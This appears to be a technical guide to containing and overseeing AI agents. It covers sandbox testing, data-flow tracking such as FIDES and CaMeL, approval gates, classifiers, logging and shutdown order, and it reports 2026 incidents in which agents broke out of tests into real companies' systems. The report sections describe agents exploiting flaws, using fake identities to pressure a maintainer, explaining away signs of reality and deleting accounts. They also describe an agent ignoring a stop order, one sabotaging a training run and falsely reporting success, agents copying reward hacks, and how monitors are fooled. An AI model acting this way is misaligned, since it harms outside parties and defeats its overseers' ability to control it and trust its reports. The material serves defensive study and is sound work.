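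The network itself has to enforce the limit on connections. Many programs use a proxy if a setting specifies one, but `fetch`, the usual Node.js function for getting a web page, ignores that setting by default. If the proxy is the virtual machine's only route out, a program that doesn't use it can't connect.

A private server can turn off its check of players' Microsoft accounts, so the virtual machine needs no login. Anyone who can reach the server can then join under any name, so it must accept connections only from the agent's machine and from people the owner trusts. On a server with other players, the agent's code can also send data out through the chat, which is another reason to keep private data off the agent's machine.

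### Testing the limits

Sandbox software can start normally without the limits its owner intended. For example, Anthropic's sandbox program still starts if its settings file is missing, but with default settings. Anthropic warns users that a normal start doesn't prove their settings loaded.

Before giving the agent real work, the builder should try to break each limit from inside, through the same tools the agent will use:

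- Read a decoy file just outside the permitted folder, both directly and through a symbolic link.
- Connect to a forbidden site by name and by numerical address, with and without the proxy.
- Upload a decoy file to a permitted service through an account that doesn't belong to the session.
- Run one program that uses too much memory and another that never ends, and check that any processes they started stop too.
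- Start a new session and look for files left by the previous one.

All of these tests should fail inside the sandbox. The builder should repeat the file and connection tests outside it, where they should succeed. Otherwise, the builder can't tell whether the sandbox blocked a connection or the site was down. The builder should also test the agent's normal work in the sandbox, because people often switch off a sandbox that blocks what they need.

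### Tracking where data came from

Some agents need private data and an outgoing connection at the same time. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers and also send messages, so its builder needs a way to control which data may go where.

Data-flow tracking attaches labels to every piece of data. In FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, one label records whether the data came from a trusted source and another can list who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who could read every part may read it. If one document is open to Ana and Ben, and another to Ben and Chloe, then for a summary of both:

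{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chloe} = {Ben}

The harness would block an attempt to email the summary to Ana. It checks the labels before each important action and doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which puts such tracking inside a special code interpreter. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain its two-model design, an earlier version of which Willison had proposed. One model plans the work without ever reading untrusted data, and a second model, which can't call any tools, reads that data.

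Suppose a user asks an agent to email Ben the total from an invoice. The first model sees only this request and writes a program. In simplified form, with invented function names, it might be:

```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")
total = ask_reader(invoice, "What is the total?")
send_email("ben@example.com", total)
```

The interpreter runs the program and labels the contents of the invoice as untrusted. The second model finds the total, which inherits the label. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks that the address came from the user and that Ben may read the total. If the invoice contains an instruction to send the user's files to somebody else, the second model can't act on it, and the program contains no code to send those files. A false total could still reach Ben, because the design prevents untrusted data from changing the sequence of actions but doesn't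 check whether the data is true.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The results are for GPT-5.2, and the attack counts cover only completed runs.

| CaMeL | Tasks completed, with no attack | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| With label checks | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks. Adding the label checks stopped the last one but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, four of 382 attacks succeeded without the checks and none with them, while completed tasks fell from 34 to 18. The benchmark may overstate how well the version without label checks resists attacks, because in about two-thirds of its pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs an action that the planned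 program would never include.

The checks can also miss leaks. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is high. If the variable is unchanged, it reveals that the balance is low, but CaMeL never marks the variable as secret because the line that would have changed it didn't run. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside its interpreter. Whether a check blocked an attempt can reveal one small fact about a secret, which can add up to the whole secret over enough attempts.

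Garby and colleagues built an agent whose interpreter is mathematically proven to track labels correctly. Using GPT-5.2 and with its checks always on, the agent completed 36 of 48 tasks, partly because its planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data before anything reads that data. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Labels can't prevent such attacks, because the user asked the agent to trust the file.

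FIDES is designed to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. Normally, once a model reads an untrusted message, the harness has to treat everything the model does next as untrusted. FIDES keeps such messages in variables that the main model can't read, and a second model answers narrow questions about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. An agent using FIDES and GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement.

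Tracking is harder for an agent that uses a screen, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule can check. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out every step in advance, with alternatives for whatever might appear on the screen. The average program grew from 52 lines to 213. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps, but they could still make the agent choose a harmful alternative, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

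The influence of untrusted data is also hard to track with labels when no text is copied. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that such data can change an agent's decision, or stay in the agent's memory and affect a later session. Their tool looks for this influence after the action, so it helps an investigator but doesn't stop the action. Tracking during a run can also slow an agent considerably, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

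The shop's data-analysis agent doesn't need any of this, because its code has no connection it could use to send the data out. If the shop later wanted the agent to email its results, the simplest safe design would be a fixed list of recipients enforced by the harness. Data-flow tracking becomes worthwhile when the agent has to choose the recipients itself.

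## When agents acted on real systems

In 2026, agents that should have stayed inside tests reached the computers of real organizations. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed such cases between July and October. Most happened in tests of hacking ability, often capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and find secret text called the flag. The testers had turned off the filters that block hacking in the models' public versions to measure the most the models could do.

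### OpenAI's disclosure of July 21

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI had given them no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing software. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

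OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to an internal research model. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

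An agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and an OpenAI team noticed this kind of access within days. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The people who handled it didn't know how significant the earlier signs were, so they rebuilt the affected service and the tests resumed. Agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The alert that led OpenAI to the full story came on July 19, nearly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet without permission.

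OpenAI restricted access to the research model, paused some training and built more isolated sandboxes. It also began requiring that its more capable models' written reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a reassessment published on September 9, Anthropic added a fourth. All four occurred during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

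| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside organization's system and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, reached several hundred rows of its data, and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
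| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped after recognizing that the company was real |

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and found the first three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Neither of the two organizations it had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

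Anthropic paused its hacking tests and moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers must now block internet access by default, verify this before each test, and confirm that every task can be solved. Prompts must also set limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if a misconfigured network gives the model access.

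### The UK tests disclosed on August 4

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two practice networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

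The overall rate of 10 in 122, or 8.2%, hides a large difference between models. One of the ten runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine used Mythos 5:

- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (20.9%)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs (2.9%)
- the other five models: 0 of 44 runs

These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

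The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring during tests, and checks that tasks are solvable.

### Anthropic's report of October 9

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller incidents, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, ran commands on a server with a basic security flaw, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also evaded limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier intrusions and says they had minimal impact.

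Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

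### Wrongly configured access

A closed network would have prevented all four intrusions by Anthropic's models, because none of the models had to break out of a contained environment. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. OpenAI later reported that a misconfigured environment at Irregular had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet too.

The other two cases had different faults. AISI's network worked as planned, but AISI had made that plan when models were less capable and acknowledges that it didn't revisit the decision soon enough. OpenAI's network was closed, but its agents broke through. Checking the settings before a test would therefore have caught Anthropic's error but not AISI's or OpenAI's.

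### Weak monitoring

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later ran the current version on the records and found that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. AISI's alert came from general security software, not from anything designed to watch the test. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

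A running monitor can also miss the problem. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as true. It flagged about 50% when the written reasoning was removed. Reading a model's reasoning is useful when the model writes openly about breaking a rule, as many of OpenAI's agents did, but it can mislead the monitor when the reasoning contains a convincing excuse. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both situations.

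### The models' own choices

Many of the agents faced tasks they could not complete. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Anthropic's internal model started looking elsewhere after its target machine shut down on schedule. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope.

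Impossible tasks don't fully explain what the agents did. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly but still went outside it. Most of the OpenAI agents involved had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They continued the intrusion because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check their method. Other agents in the same situation refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

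The harness also affected these choices. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions.

### Evidence for an honest mistake

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). The models had false information about the internet, and their prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. Realistic details are also normal in such exercises. Every model kept working toward the flag it had been told to find, and none tried to hide its actions.

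Later experiments gave this account some support. Anthropic's researchers restarted the recorded runs at chosen points, changed some of the information, and let the models continue. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of restarts. The rate fell to about 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the person running the test prohibited it.

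Giving the model a working way to quit also helped. When the researchers gave the internal model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. During the actual incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times but failed because of a fault in the harness.

### Evidence for biased reasoning and recklessness

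By September, Anthropic considered its first explanation too generous because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The best evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then decided it was in a simulation. The researchers later showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize a real system, but seldom did so while it had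 a task to finish.

The internal research model showed a weaker form of the same bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and classified 31% of its evidence as suggesting that it was. A separate copy, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, classified 66% that way.

To study recklessness, the researchers restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of restarts in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of restarts.

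Reminders also lost their effect quickly. A message restating the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of restarts if it came right before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A warning at the start of a run lasting many hours is therefore weak protection.

In one of the July report's more hopeful findings, the newest model stopped by itself. But when the researchers restarted that run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

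AISI's tests also count against the idea that false information was the main cause, since Mythos 5 targeted real people in them even though its internet access was intentional. But AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic tried to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity and found only weak hints of unspoken doubt.

Both explanations are partly right. Clear limits and a sealed network would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the models made the consequences worse by explaining away signs that a careful person would have checked. Anyone who runs an agent should assume that it may not recognize a real system, or may continue even after recognizing one.

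### Testing other models in a simulation

Anthropic tested several models on a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and reported rates over 150 runs. It also gave them ordinary technical tasks, such as software and data engineering, that they could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during other work |
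|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that treated the situation as fake were correct, so the 82% is not an estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use. Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action in a run where it had written that both the systems and the people were real.

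Anthropic emphasizes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise, both had worse rates than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady improvement. The newest models improved more clearly at staying inside the sandbox.

A training decision may explain part of the difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra tasks in which the model met a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without these tasks because employees found it more useful and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake.

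### When agents share a workspace

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes agents that stopped one another's processes in a shared workspace. An operating system normally lets a program stop any other program running under the same user account. Agents that share an account can therefore interrupt one another's work without bypassing any permission check, and a harness may record the result as an ordinary crash.

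Separate sandboxes don't prevent such interference if the agents can all write to the same place. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorized message board that they had created inside the shared service for installing software. OpenAI found that they used it to divide up work and exchange credentials, although some also blocked one another's jobs and ignored requests to pause.

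The board also let one agent's text influence another's actions, much as a prompt injection does. One agent had paused because it recognized that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Builders can limit such effects by giving each agent its own user account and files and allowing messages only through a channel that the harness records.

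### Whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and request information from, or fine, the companies that provide them. An exemption in the Act partly determines whether the Commission could use these powers over incidents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they never set out to test in real-world conditions, because they meant their hacking tests to be isolated. The Commission could reply that the agents entered real companies' systems. Claude's actions during Anthropic's internal use would be harder to describe as testing of either kind.

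## Reviewing, monitoring and stopping an agent

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but many agents have to change things that matter, such as customer records. Builders can put an *approval gate* before these actions, where each one waits for a person or a rule to allow it. The gate helps only if the reviewer can tell what the action will do.

### What each form of action reveals in advance

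| Form of action | Example | What a reviewer can tell | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured call | `refund(order=5123, amount=20)` | The function, the order and the amount | Whether the customer should get a refund |
| Script | A loop that deletes old files | The rule for choosing files | Which files match the rule |
| Shell command | `rm *.log` | The program and its options | The current folder and the names that match |
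| Named game move | `drop` | The intended move | What the character is holding |
| Mouse click | Left click at (812, 440) | A position on the screen | What is at that position |

A narrow structured call specifies its target, but a script or shell command can have different effects each time it runs. For example, `rm *.log` might delete nothing in one folder and a year of accounting records in another. The shell replaces `*.log` with the matching file names just before the program starts, so the harness can run `ls *.log` first and show the reviewer those names.

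When an agent proposes a click, the harness should show the reviewer the screenshot with the click location marked. It should then take another screenshot just before it clicks, and cancel the click if that part of the screen has changed.

A reviewer who sees only a current screenshot may lack important information that the agent saw on an earlier screen. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which information on one screen made it harmful to confirm an action on a later screen. DeepSeek agents always received the page with that information when it was on their required path, yet 39% to 87% of runs still ended in the harmful confirmation.

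In another version, the information was in an email that the agent didn't have to open. One DeepSeek model opened it in 48% of runs. It took the harmful action in 14% of those runs and in 88% of the others. The model may have been more careful in other ways when it opened the email, but the gap is large enough to justify showing reviewers the earlier screens and any related messages.

### Deleting records that match a rule

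Suppose a shop has 200 customer records and asks an agent to delete everyone whose last order was before 2024. The agent writes this script, in which the database functions are invented:

```python
for customer in db.customers():
    if customer["last_order"] < "2024-01-01":
        db.delete(customer["id"])
```

The script compares dates as text, which works when every date starts with the year. In this database, 30 customers have a correctly formatted date before 2024. Eight new customers haven't ordered anything, so their date is blank, and Python sorts blank text before all other text. Two recent customers have dates in another format, such as 14/09/2026, which sorts before "2024" because 1 comes before 2. The script would therefore delete 30 + 8 + 2 = 40 customers, ten of them by mistake.

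| What the reviewer approves | Decisions | What the reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The script, once | 1 | The blank and unusual dates, which aren't in the code |
| Each deletion | 40 | A mistake among many similar requests, or a pattern across them |
| A computed list, before any deletion | 1 | A mistake in a long list, or a customer who places an order after the list is made |

The reviewer makes 40 decisions instead of 200 when approving each deletion, because the script can read records without approval. The requests give the reviewer more information than the code alone, but a reviewer who notices the problem at the 25th request may already have approved several wrong deletions.

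The computed list is the best of these options. The script finds the matching records but has no permission to delete them. The harness then shows the reviewer all 40, grouped as 30 old dates, eight blanks and two unfamiliar formats. The groups make the error easy to notice, and the reviewer rejects the list before any data is lost. The reviewer must then decide on a corrected list, which makes two decisions instead of 40.

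After approval, the harness should delete only the records on the list, skipping any that have changed since the reviewer saw them. The list can still omit records that the script should have found. For example, a customer whose last order is dated 21/05/2019 would stay in the database, because "21" comes after "20". To catch such omissions, the reviewer should also see a sample of the records that the script would keep, including any with unusual dates.

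### How carefully people read requests

In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

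If the reviewer in the shop had a 13.6% chance of catching each of the ten mistaken deletions, independently of the others, they would catch between one and two on average. The chance of missing all ten would be:

(1 − 0.136)^10 ≈ 23%

The real chance could be higher or lower. A blank date is less obvious than a clearly dangerous command, but people working with their own data may read more carefully than the testers, who had no real project to protect.

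People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern, but the difference supports asking users to approve a meaningful list of actions once instead of approving each action separately.

People can also miss errors when they review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a detailed log of a computer-use agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Better displays may not solve this. *Plans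 They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites research in which an interface meant to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

### Blocking a call before it runs

A classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, can review every call without fatigue. In August 2026 Anthropic described one it had built for its own tests after the incidents that summer. It checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a call, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

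Anthropic later reported that its new blocking monitors "reliably catch these behaviors", but published no error rate for them. It has published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks a flagged call but lets the agent try something else. Auto mode passes the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

According to Anthropic, the auto-mode classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged calls, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but also lets more dangerous calls through. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a call approved. It also doesn't read tool outputs, which protects it from instructions hidden in them.

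Because of that second omission, the classifier in the shop would receive a request to delete old customers and a script that appears to do so, but not the blank dates. It would probably allow the script.

The published error rates vary widely with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
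| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Separate test with permitted and forbidden targets side by side | 81.0% |

The 17% figure is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the separate test, which covered jobs such as cleaning up old branches (separate versions) of a software project. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds automatically. The test deliberately used borderline cases, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but the result does show that auto mode is weak when the danger lies in choosing the wrong target.

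Anthropic found a similar weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, while the agent deletes the shared ones.

Even so, auto mode did far better than people on the clearly dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, while the testers rejected 143. Auto mode also blocked 137 of those 143, so using both would have caught only six more. As Willison points out, auto mode alone would still have let 11% through.

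Whether to end the task after a block depends on the cost of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 200 calls is:

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

Ending the task each time a classifier flags an action would make the agent almost useless for long jobs, so a classifier that ends tasks has to flag a narrower set of actions. But letting the agent continue gives it a chance to try again. When Anthropic replayed the summer's incidents, auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, and the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. Auto mode would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because Anthropic had told the classifier to permit normal hacking exercises.

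An alert also needs someone to act on it. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some valid warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

### What to record

A reviewer investigating an agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account of events.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The code or call, as the model wrote it and as the program received it | What the agent requested and whether the request changed on the way |
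| Output, errors and return codes | What the model knew before its next action |
| Changes to files and databases, with the old and new values | What the action changed |
| Network connections, with times, addresses and amounts of data | Whether information could have left the machine |
| Screenshots before and after each click | What the agent clicked and what happened |
| Game state before and after each move | What the character had, where it was and what changed |

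The harness should also record each approval and exactly what the reviewer saw. It should timestamp all of these records from a shared clock and store them outside the sandbox where the agent can't edit them. Access to the records should also be limited, because they may contain passwords and private data.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which checking the output alone wasn't enough. In a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a planned training run and put a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the approved data. The program finished without an error, and the agent reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully". It admitted the change only after the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved data. A record of file changes would have shown the new file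 before the run began. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 trials of this scenario, which the researchers had designed to provoke such behaviour.

Suppose that the shop approved the original script and a new customer later complains that her account has disappeared. A reviewer can reconstruct what happened in this order:

1. Find the deletion in the database's change record, along with its time and the process that made it.
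2. Match that process to a script and read the code that ran.
3. Look up the customer's old record, which has a blank order date.
4. Run the comparison on a copy of that record, which shows that Python treats the blank as an early date.
5. Check the approval record, which shows that the reviewer saw the code but not the list of customers.
6. Search the other 39 deletions for the same fault.

Without monitoring records, it may be impossible to confirm why an agent caused harm. ai.rud.is (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in which an agent started helper agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. One of the helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

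For an agent that uses the screen, the reviewer matches each click to the screenshot taken just before it. For a game agent, the reviewer compares the game state before and after each move. If a character loses a diamond pickaxe, the inventory record shows whether the `drop` command removed it or the character died while carrying it.

### Stopping in the right order

Telling an agent to stop is not enough. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, the user told GPT-5.5 to stop taking actions, and it later sent a message to investors while he was away. It was warning them about his fraud, but the same failure could occur when the agent is wrong. The stop has to work without the model's cooperation:

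1. **Prevent new actions.** The harness stops accepting calls from the model, cancels those waiting for approval, and turns off any schedule that would restart the agent. If someone only closes the running program, the agent may simply start another.
2. **End running processes.** This includes background programs, helper agents and jobs on other machines. A script can continue deleting records after the model that wrote it has stopped.
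3. **Revoke access.** The owner cancels the agent's passwords, keys and open sessions. Someone who has copied a key can use it from another computer even after every local process has ended.
4. **Restore a saved state.** The owner first copies the records needed for an investigation, then restores a version from before the problem began. Restoring earlier would risk letting a leftover program damage the restored copy as well.

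If data is leaving the machine, the owner should cut the network connection immediately. In some sandboxes, a person can also take over the mouse and keyboard during a session. Piao and colleagues describe this feature in AgentBay. When a session ends, AgentBay destroys the virtual environment, which removes any leftover code but also any evidence not already copied elsewhere.

Saved states work best in a private game. If an agent tears down its own house in Minecraft, the owner can reload an earlier save. On a shared server, reloading also erases whatever other players have built since the save. It doesn't undo an insult that those players have already read in the chat, or refund a purchase made with real money.

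The shop can restore the ten wrongly deleted customer records from a backup, but it should restore only those records, because replacing the whole database could erase recent orders. Actions on outside systems are harder to reverse. During the activity that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and resetting its sandbox could not have withdrawn the form. Taking down a malicious software package prevents new installations, but any computer that has already run it may have exposed its passwords.

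In such cases, the owner can only limit the harm, for example by changing the passwords and telling the people affected. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asked 30 people to compare how agents responded after causing harm, such as by sending a spam email. Participants had to list only the repairs each agent completed, not those it merely attempted. Anyone supervising a real repair should also count only completed repairs.

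### When agents copy one another's cheating

The checks described so far treat each agent separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents behave differently when they can read one another's work. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, although about 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

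Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a test for a program that adds two numbers might wrongly expect 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code would fail it. An agent could cheat by making the program return 5 for that one case, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The honest options were to submit correct code that failed the test, or to write "ABORT" and report the problem.

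Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the shared file was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

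After one accepted cheat appeared in the file, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6-terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs where an accepted cheat was visible.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them in one experiment. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still copied the approach. Seeing the cheat may have suggested to agents that cheating was acceptable and also shown them how to do it, and a rejection counters only the suggestion that it was acceptable.

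Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and the system marked no submission as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating in the final round was 12%.

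Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on their next problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

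These experiments used tasks in which only cheating could pass every test, and most began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which no cheat was planted. An agent working on mathematical proofs found that it could redefine symbols so that an unproved statement became trivially true. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

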